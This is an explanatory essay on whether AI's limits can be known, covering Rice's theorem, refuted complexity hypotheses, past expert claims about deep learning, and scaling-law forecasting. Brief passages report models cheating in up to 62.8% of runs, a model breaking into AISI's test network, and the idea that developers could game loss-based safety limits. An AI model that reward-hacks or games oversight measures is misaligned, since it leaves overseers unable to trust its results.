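Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by reduction, which here means showing that such a procedure would also solve Turing's problem. His example is a checker for programs that add 1 to any whole number, but the argument works just as well for safety. Suppose a company sells a checker that can always tell whether a program might print your password. You have another program, Q, and want to know whether it ever finishes. You write a new program that does the following:

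1. It runs Q and ignores the result.
2. If Q finishes, it prints the password.

The new program leaks the password if Q finishes, and never prints anything if Q runs forever. You could therefore use the checker's result to work out whether Q finishes, whatever program Q is. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist. To prove the same for a different property, you replace the leak with some behaviour that the checker would have to classify differently from running forever in silence.

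Like Turing's theorem, Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that is right in every case. A checker can still return "don't know" for cases it can't decide, and people can still prove things about a particular program. Suppose a company adds a filter that deletes the digits 0 to 9 from everything a chatbot writes. Anyone can prove that the combined system never prints a phone number in digits, without knowing anything about the model inside. The model could still spell the number out in words, so the proof doesn't cover everything the company wanted, and the filter makes the chatbot fairly useless for arithmetic. Programmers have proved more valuable properties of real software (see "Whether knowing the limits would reveal the direction").

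Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't even apply to a model whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, and a procedure could in principle try them all. The obstacle is how many there are. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the number is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

A computer that had checked a trillion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{30}$. Testers can therefore only sample the possible inputs. A proof can cover them all at once, just as we can prove that no even number above 2 is prime without checking each one. But a proof needs a precise statement and some regularity to exploit, and so far nobody has found both for a claim like "this language model will never help anyone build a weapon".

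### Theorems about general AI

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AGI. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can reject every unsafe system, certify every safe one and always finish in a feasible time, all at once. He accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though the check may be far too slow to carry out. For systems that rewrite themselves, he claims that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

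That conclusion is too strong if it means that people can't keep a changing system safe. A developer can avoid having to judge every possible change by allowing only those that come with a proof that the safety property still holds, though this means refusing many harmless changes. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such methods as sacrifices, but people often accept similar ones. For example, airlines ground planes with incomplete maintenance records even though most of those planes would fly safely.

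Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that being an AGI is a property of a system's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can certify it correctly in every case. Its more practical argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that calling a system general means little until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up and what resources the system may use. Suppose a system must succeed at 95% of tasks to count as general, and it fails only at tax questions, which make up 5% of them. If the share of tax questions rises to 6%, the same system no longer qualifies.

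Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that an AI system can't match human reasoning if it never makes a false claim and people trust it never to make one. Suppose the system, A, judges whether programs always finish, and may decline to answer. Someone writes a program that asks A whether the program itself always finishes. If A answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. Since A makes no false claims, it can't answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can work this out, but A can never give the correct answer.

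The proof is sound, but it depends on a very strict definition. Panigrahy and Sharan count a system as human-level only if it can solve every problem that a person can provably solve, so A fails the definition if it cannot answer one trick question aimed at it. A second AI system that trusted A could answer that question as easily as a person could. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result does not cover looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice.

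### Limits that rest on assumptions

Computers can solve some problems in principle but would take far too long. Theorems about such problems could give useful upper bounds on what AI can do, because they apply to AI systems as much as to any other program. But most of these theorems depend on unproven assumptions, and so does the limit in the one-way streets problem. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was an open question in August 2026 whether TC0 and P are the same class. If they are, a wide enough transformer could solve the one-way streets problem without writing anything down first.

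Computer scientists have explained the difficulty of a great many problems by assuming that a few basic ones are hard. Two of these were:

- **3SUM.** Given $n$ numbers, do any three of them add up to zero? The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps.
- **All-pairs shortest paths.** Given a road map with $n$ junctions, what is the shortest distance from each junction to every other? The textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps.

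The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were that no method could ever lower the exponents for these problems below 2 and 3, respectively. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted both with methods that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for shortest paths.

An AI model found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic designs that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the work, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed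 within the month.

Earlier researchers had shown that a fast way to find selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers would also give fast ways to solve 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the table problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves the table problem faster by starting from a fast multiplication method published in 1982 and leaving out the operations that only contribute to unwanted entries. Combined with the earlier results, it gives faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of related problems.

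The new 3SUM method will make no noticeable difference in practice. Even ignoring its enormous overheads, it would save about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers, and the list would need roughly $10^{376}$ numbers for the method to save half.

The refutation matters more for what it shows about the evidence. People believed the hypotheses largely because skilled researchers had tried for decades to do better and failed, much as a model might fail the same test many times. In both cases, the failures may share a cause. Fast multiplication looked like the wrong tool because it seemed useful only when someone wanted the whole table. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried a similar approach with other formulas and failed.

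For some problems, researchers now have less reason to be confident that the fastest known methods can't be beaten. One such problem is deciding whether any three of $n$ points lie on a straight line. The fastest known method still takes about $n^2$ steps, but the main reason for thinking that no faster one exists no longer holds.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that their method did not affect the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for certain logic puzzles, no method is much faster than trying every combination. Within weeks, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had disproved the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker claim about similar puzzles, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. This also disproves the strong version, which implies the ordinary one. Ramamohan Paturi, one of the researchers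 most closely associated with the hypothesis, was surprised, but Ryan Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years.

Other suspected limits have turned out to be real. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture that some formulas are fairly simple to define but impossible to calculate efficiently by arithmetic (Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*). A day later OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables in about $n^{2.25}$ operations, and proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

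The same paper contains a result that OpenAI had not announced. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers noticed a proof that the number of gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list. The best earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to the input, which shows how little anyone had been able to prove about the limits of general circuits.

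### How much support this gives step 2

Step 2 of the argument from ignorance is that researchers don't know AI's limits well enough. Rice's theorem supports the stronger-sounding claim that no method will ever reveal the limits of every possible system. But to judge AI's direction, people only need to know about the designs that somebody will actually build, and the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about each of them.

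The mathematical limits on all computers are mostly too high to help us judge what AI can do in practice. By Rice's theorem, no program can find every flaw in every piece of software. But an attacker doesn't need to find every flaw, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest test network. Defenders can't find every flaw either, so the theorem doesn't clearly favour one side. It also doesn't show that AI will fall short of people. Bédard recounts that Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and the same limits presumably apply to us.

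A useful upper bound would have to cover the tasks on which AI's direction depends, such as persuading voters or designing drugs. Somebody would first have to define the task as exactly as the one-way streets problem, and that may be harder than proving the bound. Mathematics therefore gives step 2 modest support, because nobody currently has the theorems that would fill the gap left by tests. This doesn't show that the gap is permanent, and after the autumn of 2026 it would be rash to assume so, at least for problems that people can state precisely.

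## How earlier claims about AI's limits have held up

When neither tests nor theorems give a firm upper bound, people often ask experts what AI will never be able to do. Experts have been answering for more than 60 years, so we can check their record. Frequent errors would strengthen step 2 of the argument from ignorance, while a mostly correct record would weaken it, because it would mean that somebody can identify the limits even without a proof.

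### Forty limits of deep learning

In *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the University of Oxford, compiled one of the most useful lists of claimed limits to check. She interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists and neuroscientists. She asked what they thought deep learning would never be able to do, and what stood between it and a system that could do the mental tasks required for paid work as well as an average adult.

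The experts named 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, restated 34 of them as abilities that a machine would need, for use as warning signs (see "What evidence would be needed, and how to act before it arrives"). Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Cause and effect; common sense; analogy; mathematical proof; forming abstract concepts; proposing theories; allowing for things nobody can observe |
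| Language and vision | Grammar; following long texts and stories; answering questions about pictures; keeping track of objects that are out of sight |
| Representing information | Abstract representations; attaching symbols to them (variable binding); separating observations into components; breaking tasks into smaller ones |
| Learning | From few examples; continuously; by exploring; from changing data; from scarce data; in simulations; learning how to learn; carrying skills to new fields; revising old interpretations; adding new features without disproportionate data; flexible memory |
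| Deciding | In complex environments with slow feedback; according to context; by newly given rules; choosing a measure of success; estimating uncertainty |
| Other | Designing its own network; being understandable from the inside; conscious perception |

All 25 experts considered deep learning useful. The optimists thought that more data and computing power might be enough to produce new skills such as planning, while the pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing. One pessimist called the belief in continued progress "blind faith unsupported by facts". An optimist said that anyone who put the chance of success within ten years at 0.1% was far too confident. Each camp believed that it took the uncertainty more seriously than the other did.

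Cremer also identified five questions that optimists and pessimists answered in opposite ways:

- **Abstraction.** Do current networks form abstract representations effectively?
- **Generalisation.** Is their success on unfamiliar examples a reason for optimism?
- **Explanatory models.** Does a system need a compact model of what causes what, and can deep learning build one?
- **Emergence of planning.** Will a network learn to plan far ahead if its training environment is complex enough?
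- **Intervention.** Does a system have to learn by acting on the real world, and can deep learning support that?

She didn't rule on who was right, and she had chosen the experts for variety, so the list doesn't show how common each opinion was. Many of the limitations were also things deep learning did badly at the time, and an expert who said in 2019 that it was poor at mathematical proof was correct. We can still check whether the weaknesses listed in 2019 were a good guide to the method's lasting limits.

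### Eight of the limits in 2026

Earlier sections cover most of the evidence for this check, but not the evidence on reading. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a DeepSeek language model to sort 112,303 research papers by title and abstract, and to extract details from the full text of several thousand. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who compared GPT-5 with human reviewers on a similar task in medicine. GPT-5 picked out about 91% of the relevant studies and rejected about 92% of the irrelevant ones.

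| Ability | Evidence from 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (International Business Times) | Fallen |
| Variable binding | Claude's computer-checked proofs about 3SUM (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) | Fallen |
| Following long texts | Sorting and extracting from research papers (Gringras and Salahshoor) | Fallen, at least for research papers |
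| Proposing theories | New ideas in mathematics, but doubts about other sciences (Narayanan) | Partly stands |
| Complex environments with slow feedback | Success on AISI's hardest test network (Engadget), but odd stalls in software work (Willison) | Partly stands |
| Learning from few examples | Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples (Bengio and colleagues) | Partly stands |
| Choosing a measure of success | Cheating in up to 62.8% of runs (iAfrica) | Partly stands |
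| Learning continuously | Models that summarise their own earlier text to keep going (McFadyen and colleagues) | Still stands |

Variable binding means letting a symbol stand for something and then using it consistently. If a proof begins "let $n$ be any whole number", $n$ must mean the same number throughout, and the proof checker Lean rejects a proof that mixes its symbols up. Lean accepted Claude's proofs, which shows that Claude can bind variables, even if we don't know how its network represents $n$ internally.

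Some of the other claims are harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's computer network, which is a complex environment, but a computer responds to every command, unlike a building site or a hospital ward. Whether AI can learn from few examples depends on when the learning happens. Pre-training takes vast amounts of data, but a trained model can pick up a new pattern from a handful of examples in its prompt, as o3 did with visual puzzles.

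A model that cheats has pursued the wrong measure of success, but it may still be able to tell what its user wanted. If so, its cheating reflects a tendency rather than a limit on its abilities. How often models cheat also varies widely, which suggests that deep learning doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable.

The verdict on continuous learning rests on indirect evidence. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models very long jobs, the models replaced their earlier text with summaries, much as a person who can't form new memories might keep a notebook. The summaries help, but the model's weights don't change during the job. For many jobs good summaries may be enough, in which case this limit matters less than the experts expected.

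Three of the eight limits no longer hold, four partly hold and one still holds. Even if the eight were a random sample of the 40, the share of all 40 that no longer hold could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 75%. The sample is not random, because it covers only abilities on which there is recent evidence, and companies publicise successes more than failures. Conscious perception, for example, could hardly be included, since there is no agreed test for it.

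Still, the result gives step 2 some support. Well-informed people described real weaknesses, but their list did not separate those that would disappear within seven years from those that would last.

### Marcus's wall

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten limits of deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He argued mainly that networks do well only on examples close to their training data.

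He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. The numbers were written in binary, so 12 was 1100. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, which is 1111, a network might answer 1110, which is 14, because it had never been trained to output 1 as the last digit. Adding more units and more layers did not help.

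Marcus thought that newer networks had the same weakness. Jia and Liang had tested 16 of them on questions about short passages, and their average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when one distracting sentence was added to each passage. Marcus also considered common-sense questions to be essentially outside the scope of deep learning. One of his examples was whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

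That claim no longer holds, since any current chatbot can answer the carrot question. He also claimed that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, such as that of "schmister", a made-up word for a sister between 10 and 21 years old. That no longer holds either. Gringras and Salahshoor, for example, defined their own categories in a prompt, including what did and didn't count as the date of a test, and the DeepSeek model applied them to thousands of papers.

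Marcus's claim that deep learning's answers often could not be fully trusted has held up better. Narayanan's team later found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy.

His claim about the wall is harder to judge. Nine of his ten headings begin "Deep learning thus far", and he wanted researchers to combine the method with other techniques, not abandon it. Today's systems do use programming tools and proof checkers, so he could say that deep learning alone hit a wall and that these additions got researchers past it. Cremer's experts also disagreed about what counts as deep learning, which makes it harder to say what its limits are.

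But this defence gives the additions too much credit, because Claude found its faster algorithm itself and Lean only checked the results. Marcus's claim was wrong as a forecast that progress in deep learning was about to slow. *Deep learning deeper flaws*, a reply to Marcus and other critics, called it plausible that larger networks would "just work", though it allowed that people might need a few more insights. That guess has held up better, partly because it was so loose. Marcus became less cautious. His later Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, came after GPT-3 and described a system that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had put a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it.

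### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, took a different approach. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asked why people keep expecting too much of AI, and blamed four mistaken assumptions:

- Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
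- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- Words such as "learn" and "understand" mean the same for a machine as for a person.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, and could exist without a body.

The proofs of autumn 2026 are consistent with Melanie Mitchell's earlier claims about AI's limits. Her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" listed solving complex mathematical problems among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines, and walking down a crowded pavement among the hard ones. On her account, a machine can surpass mathematicians and still be far from general intelligence. After the Riemann proof, the newsletter Understanding AI raised much the same doubt about whether success in mathematics shows that general intelligence is close.

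Her list of hard problems also included carrying on a conversation, which chatbots now do routinely. They may not understand a conversation as people do, which was her point about words. But in 2021 she said conversational companions had turned out to be much harder to build than people expected, and they arrived soon afterwards. She was right that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, which makes it harder for anyone, including her, to predict what machines will fail at.

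### A survey from 2025

Similar doubts were still common in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 researchers. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI.

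van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest models, but they also have more reason to be optimistic in public. A survey with another mix might have produced a different figure.

The models of late 2026 don't settle whether the 76% were right, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and whether reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought are part of "scaling" or something new. The report's more specific claims are easier to check. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several shortcomings that the panel behind the report saw in the designs of the time, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning, and no structured memory of past events.

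Planning has improved a great deal since then, at least over several hours, which is about how long GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into AISI's test network. That is not long-term by human standards, and the test provides little evidence about plans lasting months. Continuous learning was on Cremer's list five years earlier and has remained a limitation longer than most of the other items. An objection that experts still raise after years of progress deserves more weight than a new one.

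### Predictions of rapid success

Optimists have a poor record too, and a longer one. Mitchell collected many of their predictions:

| Prediction | Made in | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any work that a man can do (Herbert Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Failed |
| Something close to the robots of science fiction (Claude Shannon) | 1961 | 1971 to 1976 | Failed |
| AI passes human level (Shane Legg) | 2008 | Mid-2020s | Depends on the definition; failed on a broad one |
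| 10 million self-driving cars on the road (*Business Insider*) | 2016 | 2020 | Failed |
| Over a million Tesla cars with full self-driving (Elon Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Failed |

Simon was one of the founders of AI research, and Shannon invented the mathematical theory of information. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was much closer to right than either of them, since AI is now better than most people at mathematics and programming, though not at everything people do.

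Several of these predictions were wrong about the date, but not necessarily about what was possible. Driverless taxis, for example, did eventually begin to carry passengers in some US cities. A missed deadline matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to train as a lorry driver, but it is weak evidence about the limits of a method. Andrew Ng, who said he couldn't foresee the next five years, did make a prediction about ability in 2016, when he said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either then or in the near future. Marcus replied that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as an image-recognition system had recently done.

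Sometimes people went from expecting too much of AI to expecting too little. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected its new machine, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron was a very simple neural network, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* that such networks could solve only very limited kinds of problem.

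A small example shows why. Suppose one unit receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1, and switches on when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. We want it to switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires

$$\theta \ge 0, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The condition $\theta \ge 0$ keeps the unit off when both inputs are 0. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each greater than $\theta$, their sum is greater than $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$. The sum therefore can't also be $\theta$ or less, so no choice of weights works.

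An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit switches on if there is at least one but not both. Deep learning gets its name from having many such layers. Minsky and Papert's result is still correct, but it describes a limit of one design. The result and two very negative government reports contributed to a collapse in enthusiasm for the whole field in the 1970s, the first of several "AI winters".

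The perceptron result has lasted because Minsky and Papert explained exactly what the network couldn't do and why. Few of the limits that Cremer's experts named came with such an explanation. Most were based on what existing systems had failed to do, and a better system could overcome those failures.

### Research on models that are already out of date

Readers who want to know AI's current limits often turn to published research, but much of it tests older models. To measure how far behind these models were, Gringras and Salahshoor selected 18,574 papers from 112,303 candidates. The selected papers were published between 2022 and 2026 and tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. Gringras and Salahshoor scored each model on an index that combines results from many benchmarks and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they compared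 the best model tested with the best one available at the time.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year, so researchers updated their choice of model more slowly than companies released better ones. The median ranged from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to nearly 13 in education.

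The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so for the others Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication.

| How they dated the tests | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| Assumed 0 days before publication, if not stated | 14.84 |
| Assumed 180 days before publication, if not stated | 10.45 |
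| Assumed 365 days before publication, if not stated | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers with a stated date | 3.52 |

Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in other ways, including in their choice of model, so 3.52 is probably too low for the whole literature. But 10.45 could easily be too high, because many researchers wrote only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor usually counted as GPT-3.5. When they assigned those papers a model by date instead, the median fell to about 9. The gap stayed positive whichever method they used, which is good evidence that it exists, though the evidence for its size is much weaker.

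The wording of the papers makes the delay worse. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, although the researchers had tested particular models. The DeepSeek model that read the abstracts found such conclusions in a little over 40%, but Gringras and Salahshoor raised the estimate after checking a sample by hand and finding them in 53.2%. Authors also left out details that could change the result. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason step by step before answering, only 23 stated whether the researchers had turned that feature on.

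The claim that "AI cannot interpret heart scans" may describe only one old model, tested in one set-up with reasoning switched off. The abstract presents this limit of the tested set-up as a limit of a whole method.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change, and a newer model might fail in the same way. They also suspected that negative findings came from older models than positive ones, but they found no sign of this, as the difference was −0.29 points with a margin of error that included zero.

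The delay is nevertheless more of a problem for negative findings, because a failure from 2023 is weak evidence about later models, while a success from that year is still a useful lower bound in 2026. A doctor or civil servant who reads both kinds of paper will tend to underestimate what current systems can do, even if every paper was accurate about the model tested.

### The claims that people remember

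People remember failed predictions about AI's limits better than ones that have held, which is part of why any expert who says AI can't do something can seem bound to be proved wrong soon. If a sceptic says no machine will prove a great theorem and one does, newspapers report the mistake, but they don't report each year that a sceptic is still right.

Selective memory can make experts' claims about AI's limits seem much less accurate than they were. Suppose experts make 40 claims, and 20 turn out to be wrong. If people remember 80% of the wrong claims but only 20% of the right ones, they will remember 16 wrong claims and 4 right ones. The experts will seem to have been wrong 80% of the time, though they were wrong only half the time.

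In 1984, when confidence in AI was high, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations might be excessive and imagined funding collapsing within five years as self-driving vehicles failed to appear. His warning is largely forgotten, but it held up. As Mitchell notes, a new AI winter began about five years later.

Lists made in advance protect well against this kind of selective memory, because nobody can quietly drop the claims that turned out differently. Two examples are Cremer's list and AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, which collects published arguments that AI will not reach human level without "qualitatively new ideas".

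Even a complete list of earlier claims will make sceptics look worse over time. The claim that deep learning can't do something is permanently refuted once a model does it, whereas a limit that stands in 2026 may still fall in 2027. An optimist's dated prediction is permanently refuted if the date passes without the predicted advance. Simon's prediction failed in 1980, and it will still have been wrong even if machines can one day do any work that people can. Counting each side's wrong predictions is therefore a poor way to decide which of them understands AI better.

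Past victories can also make researchers too confident. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that many of them spent years hearing what neural networks could not do and then proved the sceptics wrong. They tend to assume that the claim that crime or job performance can't be predicted is one more uninformed objection, but this objection is different. A network learned to recognise speech because the sound contained the words. Whether someone will commit a crime in five years depends partly on events that have not happened yet, which no progress in deep learning can add to the data.

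## Whether trends and expert forecasts can fill the gap

People might not need to know AI's limits if they can predict where the technology is heading from its past progress, just as sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. A reliable forecast would also cover models that nobody has built yet.

### What scaling laws predict

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The loss is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows as $p$ shrinks. Developers average the loss over text the model was not trained on, and often call this average log-perplexity.

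In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data or weights. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A simple version for computation alone is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, since nobody can guess every next word. With $b = 0.05$, which is close to the 2020 estimate, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, and removing half of it takes about a million times as much. A company can train a few cheap models, fit the curve, and predict the loss of an expensive model before paying for it.

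The company doesn't learn which tasks the expensive model will be able to do. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the interesting ones have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by following a difficult argument, and a new model assigns those tokens a probability of 99% instead of 1%. That would matter a great deal to a mathematician, but it would lower the average loss by less than 0.0005.

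OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026, compares the company's loss record with what its models could do. The losses are for predicting OpenAI's own code. The second column of the table converts each loss $L$ into a typical probability for the correct token, $e^{-L}$, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Model | What it could do |
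|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Converse fluently |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Make good use of a chain of thought |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A 2026 model | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | A future model | Unknown |

Someone who knew in 2022 that the typical probability would rise by ten points could not have predicted that this would take OpenAI from a chatbot to research mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could clearly tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky put it more bluntly in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that no one on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

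### The sharp fall of 2026

Even pretraining loss has been hard to extrapolate lately. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Increasing computation by a constant factor each year would not produce that pattern, because under the formula above the loss would fall by less each year. Either computation suddenly grew much faster or the methods improved. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released the accumulated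 improvements together. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might come from OpenAI's method of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little text for the measurement and that the models don't all divide text into tokens in the same way.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A backlog would run out and the loss would then fall more slowly, whereas AI systems that improve pre-training could keep it falling quickly or make it fall faster still. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, but he bases this on an analogy with what happened in mathematics, which is weaker evidence than a fitted curve.

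Pachocki also proposed that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

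| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that companies could cheat on the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. He also objects that limiting pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that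 faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Someone who only wants to forecast can set the last two objections aside, because a company has little reason to distort a measure that nobody uses to restrain it. The objection about reinforcement learning is still serious. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. A forecaster watching only the loss would have missed most of that improvement. Training computation is not obviously a better guide, since 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

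### Trends in what models can do

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by extrapolating performance on tasks. METR's best-known chart shows how long a software task can be, in human programmer time, before a model starts to fail at it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

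From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the length of the tasks that models could manage doubled about every five months. At that rate, the best model of February 2026 would have managed tasks of about six and a half hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours looks like an acceleration, but its margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the old trend fits too. To measure the limit of a model's abilities, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the margin is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The measurements therefore become less precise as the models become more capable and more worrying.

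The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on such charts greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research, and that the gap is widening. He relies partly on OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast progress, but from a much lower starting point than the chart suggests. It is also uneven, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users.

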